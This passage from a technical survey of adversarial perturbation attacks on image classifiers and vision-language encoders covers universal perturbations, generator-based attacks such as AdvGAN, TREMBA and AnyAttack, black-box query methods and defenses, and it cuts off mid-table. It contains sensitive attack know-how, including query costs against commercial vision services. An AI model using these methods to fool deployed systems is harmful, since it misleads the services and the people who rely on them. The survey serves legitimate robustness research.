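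But these features are only a small part of what a classifier uses. Park and colleagues perturbed images toward random classes, relabeled them with those classes, and trained new networks on the result, so only the perturbations were useful for predicting the labels. Networks trained with perturbations made for individual images classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for networks trained with universal perturbations and 10% for guessing. A universal perturbation seems to rely on a few strong patterns that work on almost any background, and to leave out many subtler cues that help distinguish the classes.

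### Defenses against universal perturbations

The obvious defense is to compute some universal perturbations, add them to training images, and continue training with the correct labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on VGG-F with ten perturbations. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the fooling rate was 80.0%, and further rounds didn't help.

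Hayes and Danezis ran a similar contest for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, training a new generator and then retraining the target in each round. The target learned to classify almost all of the current generator's examples correctly, but the next generator found new examples that fooled it. By the last round, attack success had fallen by only 25%.

Shafahi and colleagues instead update the perturbation throughout training. For each batch of images, they adjust the network's weights to lower the loss and then adjust a single universal perturbation to raise it:

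min over w, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of the average loss L(w, x + δ)

The perturbation carries over from batch to batch, so the network never faces a fixed target and the defender never has to start a new attack from scratch. This takes about twice as long as ordinary training. They attacked the finished CIFAR-10 networks with new universal perturbations under an L∞ budget of 8:

| Training | Accuracy under universal attack | Accuracy on ordinary images |
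|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2% | 95.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method, per image | 51.0% | 91.4% |
| Projected gradient descent, per image | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Universal perturbation | 91.8% | 93.5% |

A network that resists every perturbation within a budget also resists universal ones, which are a special case. But training for full resistance takes longer and, here, loses more accuracy on ordinary images. Shafahi and colleagues considered it impractical for ImageNet at the budgets that universal attacks use. Universal training is faster and loses less accuracy because it protects only against universal perturbations, so its 91.8% result does not measure resistance to attacks made for individual images.

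*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) also aims for a better balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, shared adversarial training takes about 20 times as much computation as normal training. The survey also describes a later refinement of Shafahi and colleagues' method that keeps a separate perturbation for each class, because universal perturbations don't affect all classes equally.

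Akhtar, Liu and Mian put a second network in front of an unmodified classifier to remove universal perturbations, and added a detector to flag them. Shafahi and colleagues warn that attackers who knew about similar filters have easily defeated them with perturbations made for individual images.

*The Power of Many* (2025) uses a generator for defense. It trains the generator to produce a difficult perturbation for any image in a single run, then uses it to prepare training data for more robust classifiers. The paper uses "universal" differently, to mean that the generator is meant to work against many classifiers. The perturbation itself changes with each image.

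## How can perturbations be generated when the target returns only scores?

The generators in the previous section learned from the target's gradient. An attacker who receives only scores has to estimate that gradient or do without it.

*MAZE* (2020) and *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) copy a target model by estimating its gradient from queries. A generator produces synthetic images, and the attacker trains the copy on the target's answers to them. To train the generator, the attacker estimates from queries how the loss changes with each value in the generated image, then uses the chain rule to carry the estimate back to the generator's weights. For the same number of queries, this is far more accurate than estimating a slope for each weight directly, since a generator typically has millions of weights. The same technique could train a generator of perturbations.

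This is still expensive. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries to estimate each gradient with NES. At that rate, a batch of 32 images takes 1,600 queries, and 10,000 training steps take 16 million, which would cost $38,400 at the price they quoted for Clarifai's service. Attackers can avoid most of this cost by training the generator on a copy of the target, by searching for a perturbation without a generator, or by training the generator on other models and querying the target only to choose the generator's inputs.

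### AdvGAN's three losses

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, a generator that takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x) made for that image. In the basic version, the attacker has full access to the target during training. The generator lowers a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

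- L_adv measures whether the perturbed image fools the target. Xiao and colleagues used the targeted margin loss, with a floor at 0.
- L_GAN measures realism. A discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is an unaltered original, and the loss is the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))). The discriminator tries to raise it and the generator tries to lower it.
- L_hinge limits the size of the perturbation. It is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), so a perturbation shorter than c costs nothing.

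AdvGAN can use a discriminator, unlike generators of universal perturbations, because the attacker has plenty of original images to train it on. The discriminator also seemed to help the attack. On handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, the full loss gave a success rate of 98.3%. Removing the discriminator lowered the rate to 91.1%, and also replacing the hinge with a plain penalty on the perturbation's length lowered it to 86.2%.

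The evidence for realism is weaker. Xiao and colleagues showed people 100 pairs of original and perturbed photographs for two seconds each, and the participants chose the perturbed one as more realistic 49.4% of the time. But the L∞ limit was only 0.01, about two and a half steps of an 8-bit pixel, and most perturbations that small would be hard to notice even without a discriminator.

Xiao and colleagues called this attack "semi-whitebox". "Semi" refers only to how long the attacker has the weights, since every training step uses the target's exact gradient through L_adv. Once trained, the generator produces 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an attack that optimizes each image separately.

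### Distilling the target once or repeatedly

For attackers without the weights, Xiao and colleagues replaced the target with a distilled surrogate. In static distillation, the attacker submits a set of ordinary images, trains the surrogate to match the target's outputs, and then trains the generator against the finished surrogate. Dynamic distillation alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the surrogate fixed, and train the generator and discriminator against it.
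2. Keep the generator fixed, and submit its latest adversarial examples to the target. Train the surrogate to match the target's replies to these examples as well as to the original images.

These are the success rates for targeted attacks, with an L∞ budget of 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Target | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Digits, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
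| Digits, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

Static distillation matches the surrogate to the target on ordinary images, but the attack depends on the two models also matching on perturbed ones. The generator is trained to fool the surrogate, so its perturbations may exploit errors that the target doesn't share. Suppose there are two classes, "cat" and "dog", and the generator perturbs a picture of a cat so that the surrogate gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, while the target still gives "cat" 0.95. The cross-entropy between their outputs is 2.19, and it would fall to 0.20 if the surrogate matched the target exactly. Static distillation never measures this disagreement. Dynamic distillation adds the perturbed image to the surrogate's training data, which removes this error, so the generator must learn a different perturbation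 to fool the surrogate.

The surrogate's architecture probably accounts for much of the difference between targets. The surrogate had the same architecture as model C, where static distillation already worked 87.3% of the time. Dynamic distillation added only 7 percentage points there, compared with 63 on model A and 68 on the ResNet. A surrogate built like the target is more likely to make the same errors on images that neither has seen.

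Dynamic distillation also uses more queries. With 10,000 images, static distillation takes 10,000 queries, and each dynamic round over all the images takes another 10,000 because the perturbations have changed. Xiao and colleagues don't report their query counts, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement a static surrogate could have gained from the same number of queries on ordinary images.

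The generator's gradient in the dynamic attack comes entirely from the surrogate, so a perturbation works only if the surrogate and the target respond to it in the same way. The extra queries make this more likely, but the attack still depends on transfer, although it has been described as not doing so. The attack may not need scores, since an attacker can treat a label as a probability of 1 for that class and compute the cross-entropy as before. The surrogate would then learn less from each reply.

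AdvGAN was much weaker against models trained on adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues generated examples without knowing about the defense, then tested them on three defended versions of the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The examples succeeded 12% to 24% of the time, only slightly more often than examples from the fast gradient sign method built on another network. In a public challenge from Mądry's group, a hardened digit classifier still classified 92.76% of AdvGAN's examples correctly. This was the best result submitted at the time for an attack without full access to the model.

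Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, add that AdvGAN's perturbations are often too visible and transfer poorly to other models. Their generator changes the image in several small steps, much as projected gradient descent does. They also found that perturbations learned under a tight budget can remain effective when scaled up, so they tune the training budget separately from the attack budget.

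### Searching for one universal perturbation

An attacker can also search directly for a universal perturbation. Because it has to work on images in general, the attacker can test each candidate on different images and avoid the long series of near-identical queries that reveals an ordinary score-based attack. *You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to make only one or two queries per image.

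They reduced the search to a few numbers by optimizing a small square tile and repeating it across the image. A tile of 3 by 3 pixels has only 27 entries, compared with 150,528 for a full ImageNet perturbation. The one-query version, YOQO, searches for the tile with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES:

1. Draw a group of tiles from a normal distribution.
2. Repeat each tile to fill an image, add the result to a batch of new images, and query the target once for each.
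3. Rank the tiles by their average loss.
4. Move the distribution toward the highest-ranked tiles, and adjust its shape to avoid directions that make no difference.

Testing tiles on different images makes the results noisy. Suppose one tile raises the loss on an image from 3.0 to 3.1, and another raises the loss on a different image from 0.5 to 0.9. The second tile is better, but the attacker sees only 3.1 and 0.9 and ranks the first one higher. Using a batch of images for each tile averages out some of the differences between images. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the tiles, so a few extreme losses can't dominate.

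The two-query version, YOQT, removes most of this noise. It submits each image twice, once with a small change z added to the current perturbation and once with z subtracted, and estimates the gradient from the difference between the two losses, as NES does. An image's difficulty affects both of its losses, so it largely cancels in the difference.

These are the untargeted success rates on new images that the target had classified correctly. The ImageNet attacks used an L∞ budget of 0.05 and 40,000 images, so YOQO made 40,000 queries and YOQT made 80,000:

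| Target | YOQO | YOQT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| VGG-16 | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.4% | 64.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.0% | 45.8% |

The second query mattered most when the attacker had few images. With 500 handwritten digits, YOQT succeeded 88.7% of the time and YOQO 15.1%.

Attackers with full access do better. Zhang and colleagues' directly trained perturbation fooled a similar VGG16 network on 94.3% of images, under a smaller budget of 10/255. An attacker with scores may also prefer to attack each image separately. Square Attack averaged 74 queries per image against a ResNet-50 in Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, and at that rate YOQT's 80,000 queries would be enough for about 1,080 separate attacks. YOQT therefore saves queries only for an attacker with more images than that, and it fails on more than a quarter of them. Its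 other advantage is that it never submits a long series of similar images.

Both versions need the target's scores, and the untargeted attack also needs each image's correct label to compute the loss. An attacker without labels could first use the target to classify the clean image, but this would take an extra query on nearly the same image.

Targeted universal attacks don't need correct labels, because the attacker can compare the target class's score with the highest score among the other classes. But they need larger tiles and far more queries. On ResNet-50, YOQT took 4 million queries to reach success rates of 44% to 52% for three target classes. The abstract of Willmott and colleagues' paper gives 66% for ImageNet, but this seems to be the result for handwritten digits, where the average was 66.8%. YOQO took 40 million queries to reach 21% for one class. The ImageNet collection the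 researchers drew on has only about 14 million images, so some had to be reused.

### When labels are enough

The evolutionary method in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* needs only the target's predicted labels, not its scores. It keeps 50 candidate perturbations, each with the same dimensions as the image, and counts how many of 64 images the target misclassifies with each one. It subtracts a penalty from that count if the perturbation is too large, then combines the best candidates and randomly changes some of their entries. It switches to new images every four generations. The run lasted 64 generations, so testing every candidate on all 64 images in each generation would take about 205,000 queries.

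The label for one image shows an attacker only whether the attack worked, not by what margin, but the number of misclassifications over 64 images can serve as a score. If one perturbation causes 23 misclassifications and another causes 20, the attacker can prefer the first. This score is coarse, and when about half the images are misclassified, the rate can easily differ by 6 percentage points from one batch to the next.

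The final perturbation reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. The search used only GoogLeNet, but the perturbation transferred to two other models, reducing ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% and a vision transformer's from 81.1% to 58.2%.

Most of this damage seems to have come from the noise the search started with. In the example run, the share of misclassified images rose only from 51.6% in the first generation to 54.7% in the last. Over a full run, the perturbation's length fell from about 110 to about 40, measured on the network's normalized inputs. The search therefore mainly made the noise smaller without making it less effective. This is useful but gives little evidence that the method found the shared class boundaries that full-access attacks exploit.

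Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, had already built a universal perturbation from labels alone. At each step, their method tries adding and subtracting a pattern of diagonal stripes, counts how many images change label in each case, and keeps the version that changes more labels. They argue that stripes are a good choice because the first layers of image networks respond strongly to them. The method compares each label with the one the target gave the clean image, so the attacker doesn't need the correct labels.

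### Searching a generator's inputs

An attacker with surrogate models can first train a generator on them, then use the target's scores to choose the generator's input. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019) introduced one such attack, TREMBA. *Back in Black* (2021), which compares recent attacks, describes it as a combination of transfer and query attacks. The "embedding" in the title of Huang and Zhang's paper belongs to the attacker's generator, and the target returns only scores.

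TREMBA's generator has two parts. An encoder E compresses the image into a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, and a decoder D turns z into a perturbation:

δ = ε · tanh(D(z))

As in NAG, the tanh function keeps the perturbation within the L∞ budget. The attack has two stages:

1. Train the encoder and decoder on surrogate models, using their gradients and a margin loss.
2. For each image, start from z = E(x). Use NES to estimate how the target's margin changes with z, and adjust z until the target makes the desired mistake.

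The short latent vector helps because the error of NES grows with the number of unknowns. One version that Huang and Zhang tested had 512 latent numbers. For a roughly linear score and the same number of queries, the relative squared error is about 293 times smaller with 512 latent numbers than with 150,528 pixel values.

A small search space isn't enough by itself, though. An earlier attack, AutoZOOM, also searched a compressed representation, but its network had learned only to reconstruct images. Huang and Zhang compared the two attacks on ImageNet by trying to make classifiers label each image as a tench, a kind of fish. The L∞ budget was 0.03125, with up to 50,000 queries per image. The averages count failures at the query limit, up to the success rate of the best attack:

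| Attack | VGG19 success | VGG19 queries | MobileNetV2 success | MobileNetV2 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES on pixels | 94.9% | 12,283 | 97.8% | 10,276 |
| AutoZOOM | 25.8% | 40,195 | 27.0% | 39,689 |
| P-RGF, starting from a surrogate's example | 98.1% | 2,262 | 91.6% | 10,048 |
| TREMBA | 98.5% | 853 | 99.2% | 1,210 |

The surrogates included VGG16, which is closely related to VGG19, but no version of MobileNet. P-RGF, which uses the surrogates' gradients to guide its search, needed more than four times as many queries on MobileNetV2 as on VGG19, while TREMBA needed only 42% more. Huang and Zhang attribute TREMBA's smaller increase to patterns that different classifiers share. TREMBA's perturbations for "tench" contained shapes like fish scales, whereas those from projected gradient descent looked like noise.

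The query counts do not include the preparation for the attack. Huang and Zhang trained the generator on 49,000 images and needed a separate generator for each target class. They also used surrogates trained to recognize the same 1,000 classes as the targets, which an attacker might not have.

For untargeted attacks, TREMBA needed 61 to 183 queries on average, compared with about 900 to 1,250 for NES. Against Google's Cloud Vision service, TREMBA changed the top label for nine of ten images with an average of 8 queries, while NES succeeded on seven with an average of 245. Ten images are too few to compare the success rates. TREMBA's low average suggests that the generator's first perturbation often worked without much searching.

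TREMBA was less effective against an ImageNet model trained on adversarial examples, although its surrogate had the same kind of defense. It succeeded on 49.6% of images, compared with 29.7% for NES. Its generator also produced weaker starting points, so Huang and Zhang tried improving z on the surrogate before querying the target. This reduced the average number of queries from 5,985 to 4,771, with almost the same success rate.

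### Image-like perturbations

*AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network that converts images into random-looking numbers and back. The flow has learned only what ordinary images look like. AdvFlow converts the original image into these numbers, uses NES to search for small changes to them that lower the target's margin, and converts the result back into an image. It then clips the image to the L∞ budget.

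AdvFlow helps because changing one latent number affects many pixels together. Even if the attacker changes the latent numbers independently, the resulting pixel changes follow patterns found in real images. AdvFlow doesn't reduce the number of unknowns, because its network is invertible and so the latent vector has as many entries as the image.

This made the attack slower on ordinary classifiers but more effective on defended ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues compared it with NATTACK, a relative of NES that works on pixels, using CIFAR-10 networks and a budget of 8/255. The query averages cover only images on which all four of the attacks they tested succeeded:

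| Target | NATTACK success | NATTACK queries | AdvFlow success | AdvFlow queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 238 | 99.4% | 949 |
| Adversarially trained | 39.0% | 875 | 41.2% | 422 |

AdvFlow's examples were also harder to detect than NATTACK's. Given one adversarial example and one clean CIFAR-10 image, the best of three detectors would rank the adversarial example as more suspicious 98% of the time for NATTACK and 67% of the time for AdvFlow. AdvFlow's figure rose to 99.5% when its flow had random instead of trained weights, so the advantage came from learning about real images. The advantage was much smaller on photographs of house numbers, where one of the three detectors detected AdvFlow's examples more easily than NATTACK's.

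### Querying the target while an image takes shape

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. The diffusion attack that Chen and colleagues published in November 2026 queries the target between those steps. It works on one photograph at a time:

1. Run the last five of the model's 20 steps in reverse, which turns the photograph's compressed representation into a noisier version.
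2. Use a score-based attack to change this representation slightly, decoding each candidate into an image and submitting it to the target. Try to raise the probability of the strongest wrong class.
3. Remove some of the noise, and repeat the attack on the result. After five steps, decode the final image.

The attack therefore runs six times per image, with 120 queries each time, for a total of at most 720. The later denoising steps also smooth out unnatural details that the earlier changes introduced.

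Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven classifiers. With ZO-signSGD as the score-based attack, the classifiers' average accuracy fell to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% under APA-GC, the best transfer attack they tested. The score-based attack's images also looked more natural as measured by FID, a standard statistical measure for which lower is better. They scored 59.6, compared with 72.0 for APA-GC's images and 57.8 for the original photographs.

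APA-GC makes no queries, so the attackers in this comparison have different resources. With 360 queries instead of 720, the best version of the new attack left 21.3% accuracy, a weaker result than APA-GC's. The transfer results are also averages over many surrogates, so an attacker who could identify a good one would do better.

Chen and colleagues then used the diffusion model's text prompt to strengthen the attack. One method steers each step toward the class that the target currently ranks as the strongest alternative. At its strongest setting, it lowered accuracy to 6.1% but raised FID to 67.4. This steering can add real features of the other class, so some of the target's new answers may be partly right. A second method uses extra queries to search for a small change to the original prompt. It barely affected FID, but with ZO-signSGD, using about the same number of extra queries on the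 image itself worked better.

They also compared their attack with Latent-HSJA, which searches a generator's latent space using only labels. Latent-HSJA reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 39.4% after 720 queries but only to 45.2% after 7,200, while their score-based attack reduced it to 10.3% after 720. The label-only attack did worse with more queries because it starts from an image of another class and moves toward the original along the class boundary, so its final examples are barely misclassified. Saving these examples as 8-bit images rounds their pixel values, which pushes many of the examples back across the boundary. An attacker who stopped a little further from the boundary could avoid some of these failures, so the comparison overstates the value of scores.

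A better label-only method might narrow the difference further. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that Latent-HSJA has too few directions to search and loses detail when it reconstructs the image. Their attack decodes the latent vector before and after a change, then adds only the difference between the two decoded images to the original photograph. After 5,000 queries, their images had a structural similarity to the originals above 0.99, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.68 for Chen and colleagues' prompt-search version.

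That low similarity reflects another difference from TREMBA and AdvFlow. Chen and colleagues limit each change to the latent representation but not how far the final pixels may move. This makes the results hard to compare with those of attacks under a perturbation budget, especially against defended models. Four adversarially trained classifiers averaged only 9.6% accuracy under the attack, but such training usually prepares a model for perturbations within a fixed budget, and these images may lie well outside it. The attack also produces no universal perturbation or reusable generator, so each new photograph can take another 720 queries.

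## Do generators trained on another model's features fool the target?

The attacks in the previous section used the target's scores to train a surrogate or search for a perturbation. An attacker who gets no scores can train a generator on a surrogate's features and use it against a target they have never queried. These are transfer attacks, because the attacker sees none of the target's features and, unlike in attacks on a public encoder, can't compute them. Researchers often group such attacks with gray-box ones.

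### Why attack the middle layers?

A classifier's last layer is specific to its label set. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs, while one that identifies birds may have 200. A perturbation that exploits the boundaries between ImageNet's classes may have no effect on the bird classifier, but both networks need to detect edges and textures.

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) made this argument by producing images that strongly activate individual filters in several networks. The earliest filters responded to colors and edges, the middle ones to textures, and the last ones to objects. The middle filters looked similar across networks, even those trained on different tasks. Attacks on the earliest layers needed larger perturbations, and attacks on the last layers transferred poorly.

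Their generator takes an image x and outputs a changed image, which the attacker clips so that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. If x̂ is the clipped image and f_ℓ gives the surrogate's features at layer ℓ, training maximizes

L = ‖f_ℓ(x̂) − f_ℓ(x)‖²

This is the displacement objective from the section on public encoders, except that the attacker adjusts the generator's weights over many images. The loss doesn't use labels, so the attacker can train on any collection of images.

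Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (BIA), instead minimize the cosine similarity between the two sets of features. The two losses can favor different perturbations. Suppose a layer's two features have values (4, 3) for the clean image. Changing them to (8, 6) gives a squared distance of 25 but leaves the cosine at 1. Changing them to (0, 5) gives a smaller squared distance, 20, but lowers the cosine to 0.6. Maximizing the squared distance therefore favors the first change, although doubling every feature may only make the network more confident in the same answer.

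The attacker also has to choose a layer. Nakka and Salzmann tried about five blocks of layers for each surrogate and found that the best choice didn't depend on the target. An attacker can therefore choose the layer by testing on some other model.

Evidence about which layers are most alike is mixed. Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, averaged the feature maps in each layer of VGG-16 and compared them with those of three other networks, on a scale where 1 means identical:

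| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

They concluded that an attacker should target the first layer. But layer 6 is more than a third of the way through VGG-16 and only 4% of the way through ResNet-152, so the comparison doesn't match layers at similar depths. Averaging the maps also hides any individual filters that the networks share.

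### Training on paintings, testing on photographs

The first cross-domain generators still used class outputs. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer, Khan and colleagues trained generators on paintings, comics and chest X-rays and tested them on ImageNet photographs. They applied cross-entropy to the difference between the logits for the perturbed and clean images.

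At the start of training, the perturbation is weak and the logits for the clean and perturbed images are nearly equal, so the softmax of their difference gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001. The gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is therefore about 0.999 in size, even on confidently classified images, where ordinary cross-entropy has a tiny gradient. When the generator was trained on paintings with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the new loss raised fooling rates on four other networks by 7 to 9 percentage points.

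Naseer and colleagues reported fooling rates of up to about 99% with an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. When Nakka and Salzmann tested the method with paintings, its fooling rate was 97.5% to 99.9% on the surrogate network, but 46% to 96% on the others.

Nakka and Salzmann compared this loss with their own, using five ImageNet classifiers in turn as the surrogate and testing each generator on the other four. These are the average fooling rates on 5,000 photographs, again with a budget of 10. They exclude the surrogate itself, which some of the paper's own averages include:

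| Training images | Naseer's class-output loss | Middle-layer loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Comics | 75.8% | 88.6% |
| Paintings | 71.3% | 85.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 37.2% | 56.7% |

The middle-layer loss did better with every set of images. With that loss, 40,000 comics worked at least as well as 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. X-rays worked much less well. Nakka and Salzmann suggest this is because paintings activate many of the same middle-layer channels as photographs, while X-rays share fewer.

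The attacker in these tests still had a surrogate trained to recognize ImageNet's classes. Both groups also tried CheXNet as the surrogate. It was trained to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, but its developers had started from weights trained on ImageNet, so it wasn't completely independent of the targets' training data. With CheXNet, Naseer and colleagues' generator fooled ResNet-50 on 31.5% of photographs when trained on paintings and 22.0% when trained on X-rays, compared with 18.1% for random noise.

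Nakka and Salzmann's loss averaged 68.5% in this setting, compared with 50.0% for Naseer's loss and 59.0% for the older GAP generator, which uses ordinary class outputs. However, Nakka and Salzmann measured 55.3% for Naseer's method on DenseNet-121 with paintings, while Naseer and colleagues had reported 29.0% for the same setup and budget, so differences in training can evidently matter as much as the choice of loss.

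The middle-layer perturbations also disrupted object detectors, which both locate and name objects. With a budget of 16, generators trained on comics against image classifiers reduced four detectors' average score from 62.7 to 10.0 out of 100. Generators trained with Naseer's loss reduced it to 21.1.

### Targets with different labels

BIA reverses the direction, training generators on ImageNet and testing them on tasks with other label sets. Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy that remains after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. They attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), STL10 and house numbers with a budget of 10. Average accuracy was 85.4% without an attack:

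| Surrogate | Naseer's loss | BIA | BIA with random normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.0% | 59.9% | 57.3% |
| VGG-19 | 74.3% | 59.9% | 58.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.9% | 64.6% | 62.0% |
| DenseNet-169 | 65.1% | 66.7% | 62.9% |

The middle-layer loss helped a great deal with the two VGG surrogates, barely with ResNet-152, and not at all with DenseNet-169. Random normalization, which varies the brightness and contrast of the training images to imitate other datasets, improved the attack with all four surrogates.

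The averages hide large differences between tasks. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, BIA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.3% to 22.5%, but accuracy on house numbers fell only from 96.0% to 90.4%. The house-number images are close-ups of digits with about half the contrast of ImageNet photographs, so the features that matter for ImageNet may matter less for them.

BIA was more effective against classifiers that distinguish kinds of birds, cars and aircraft, cutting their average accuracy from 90.9% to 51.1%. Accuracy fell to 40.7% when the loss gave more weight to the parts of the image where the surrogate's features were strongest on average, which tend to be where the object is.

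### One pattern or a new one for each image?

The generators used by Naseer and colleagues, BIA, and Nakka and Salzmann take an image as input and can produce a different perturbation for each image, although Naseer and colleagues call theirs a "universal function". Hashemi and colleagues instead gave their generator random numbers to produce a universal perturbation, which is a single perturbation that can be added to any image.

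Hashemi and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 ImageNet photographs to minimize

L = −0.7 · L_CE − 0.3 · log ‖A₁(x + v)‖

where v is the perturbation, L_CE is the cross-entropy for the correct class, and A₁ is the surrogate's average first-layer feature map. The second term makes the first layer's outputs larger, the same goal that Ban and Dong later pursued for public encoders. These are the fooling rates on networks other than the surrogate, with a budget of 10:

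| Surrogate and target | Iterative method | GAP | Hashemi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 to VGG-16 | 47.0% | 70.5% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-152 to VGG-19 | 45.5% | 70.4% | 82.4% |
| VGG-16 to VGG-19 | 73.1% | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-152 | 63.4% | 30.3% | 36.3% |

The first-layer term probably accounts for much of the improvement over GAP, because the two generators are otherwise similar. But in the last row, both generators did far worse than the iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which uses neither a generator nor a feature loss.

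A generator that sees the image has an advantage, as GAP's targeted tests with full access showed, but the size of that advantage is hard to measure for transfer attacks. For transfer from ResNet-152 to VGG-16, Hashemi and colleagues measured 70.5% for GAP's universal version, and Nakka and Salzmann measured 93.2% for a GAP generator that saw the image. The second generator also trained on 120 times as many photographs, so the 23-point difference isn't due to the input alone.

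A generator may make little use of the image it perturbs. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) found that BIA and Nakka and Salzmann's generator produced nearly the same pattern for every image. In one example, the perturbation left about 83% of the attacked layer's 512 channels largely unaffected. The most affected channels all responded to a circular texture, and circles covered the perturbed images. Such a perturbation is likely to transfer only if the target also responds strongly to that texture.

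### A generator for each channel

NAT avoids this concentration on one texture by training a separate generator for each channel. Nakka and Alahi first trained 512 generators for 15 minutes each on a small part of ImageNet, about 128 hours in total. They ranked the generators by how well they fooled DenseNet-121 and trained the best 40 fully. All the generators in this comparison used VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10. The figures are average fooling rates on 41 ImageNet models:

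| Generator | 16 convolutional networks | 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 7 transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP, class outputs | 59.2% | 27.2% | 16.0% |
| Naseer, class outputs | 60.9% | 34.2% | 17.9% |
| BIA, middle layer | 64.8% | 32.7% | 18.9% |
| Nakka and Salzmann, middle layer | 71.5% | 35.4% | 15.5% |
| NAT, one attempt | 84.0% | 53.6% | 25.0% |
| NAT, ten attempts | 93.9% | 74.1% | 44.9% |

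The last row counts an image as a success if any of ten generators fooled the target. To know which one worked, the attacker needs at least a label from the target, so this is no longer a query-free attack.

The results support the feature explanation for convolutional networks, which are built like the surrogate. On transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, Nakka and Salzmann's middle-layer loss did slightly worse than both class-output losses. VGG-16 may also have been a poor surrogate. In Nakka and Salzmann's own tests on ImageNet, it gave an average fooling rate of 71.6% on other networks, compared with 94.9% for DenseNet-121.

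*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, supports this suspicion. It tested seven generator-based attacks on the same 13 targets, with a budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. Nakka and Salzmann's generator made a Swin transformer misclassify 94.1% of images, whereas in the NAT comparison it had fooled a Swin transformer on only 17.9%. The larger budget must account for some of the difference, but the result shows these generators can fool some transformers.

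On the same benchmark, generators seem to have improved less than individual papers imply. Nakka and Salzmann's 2021 generator had the highest average error rate, at 75.1%, followed by Naseer's 2019 generator at 69.6%. The best of the other five, which didn't include NAT, averaged 58.5%.

### Generators against vision-language encoders

Because encoders such as CLIP handle both images and text, an attacker can aim at any content they can describe or show. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained a generator that takes the embedding of a target image x and produces noise to add to an unrelated image x_r. With E as the surrogate encoder and G as the generator, the goal is

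E(x_r + G(E(x))) ≈ E(x)

If x shows a dog and x_r a landscape, the encoder should treat the perturbed landscape like the picture of the dog. The generator does not take the landscape as input, so its noise must be universal in the sense that it works on any image, but each target image x needs its own noise. The loss uses the encoder's final embedding instead of a middle layer, and it rewards similarity to x and penalizes similarity to the other images in the batch.

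The generator was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned it with two additional surrogates and tested it on a larger version of CLIP, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. When that model ranked captions by how well they matched each perturbed image, the target image's caption came first 12.0% of the time and was in the top ten 47.4% of the time. Without the two extra surrogates, these figures were 4.8% and 23.6%.

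Another test showed 100 perturbed images to two commercial models from 2024 and asked whether the target's caption was relevant. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the caption at least partially relevant for 31% of the images, and GPT-4o mini did so for 38%. "Partially relevant" is a generous standard, but the weakest attacks scored 0% on both models, so chance agreement was probably rare.

A generator isn't necessarily the best way to find a universal perturbation for these encoders. Hierarchical refinement, a 2026 attack by Zhang and colleagues, optimizes the image perturbation directly and also replaces one word of the text. With CLIP as the surrogate and a budget of 12/255, it made ALBEF, another vision-language model, fail to find the right caption for 41.0% of images. C-PGC, a generator-based attack that also changes both image and text, succeeded on 25.2%.

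The image perturbation is only part of the attack, as tests of each change alone on ALBEF show:

| What the attacker changes | Finding a caption for an image | Finding an image for a caption |
|---|---|---|
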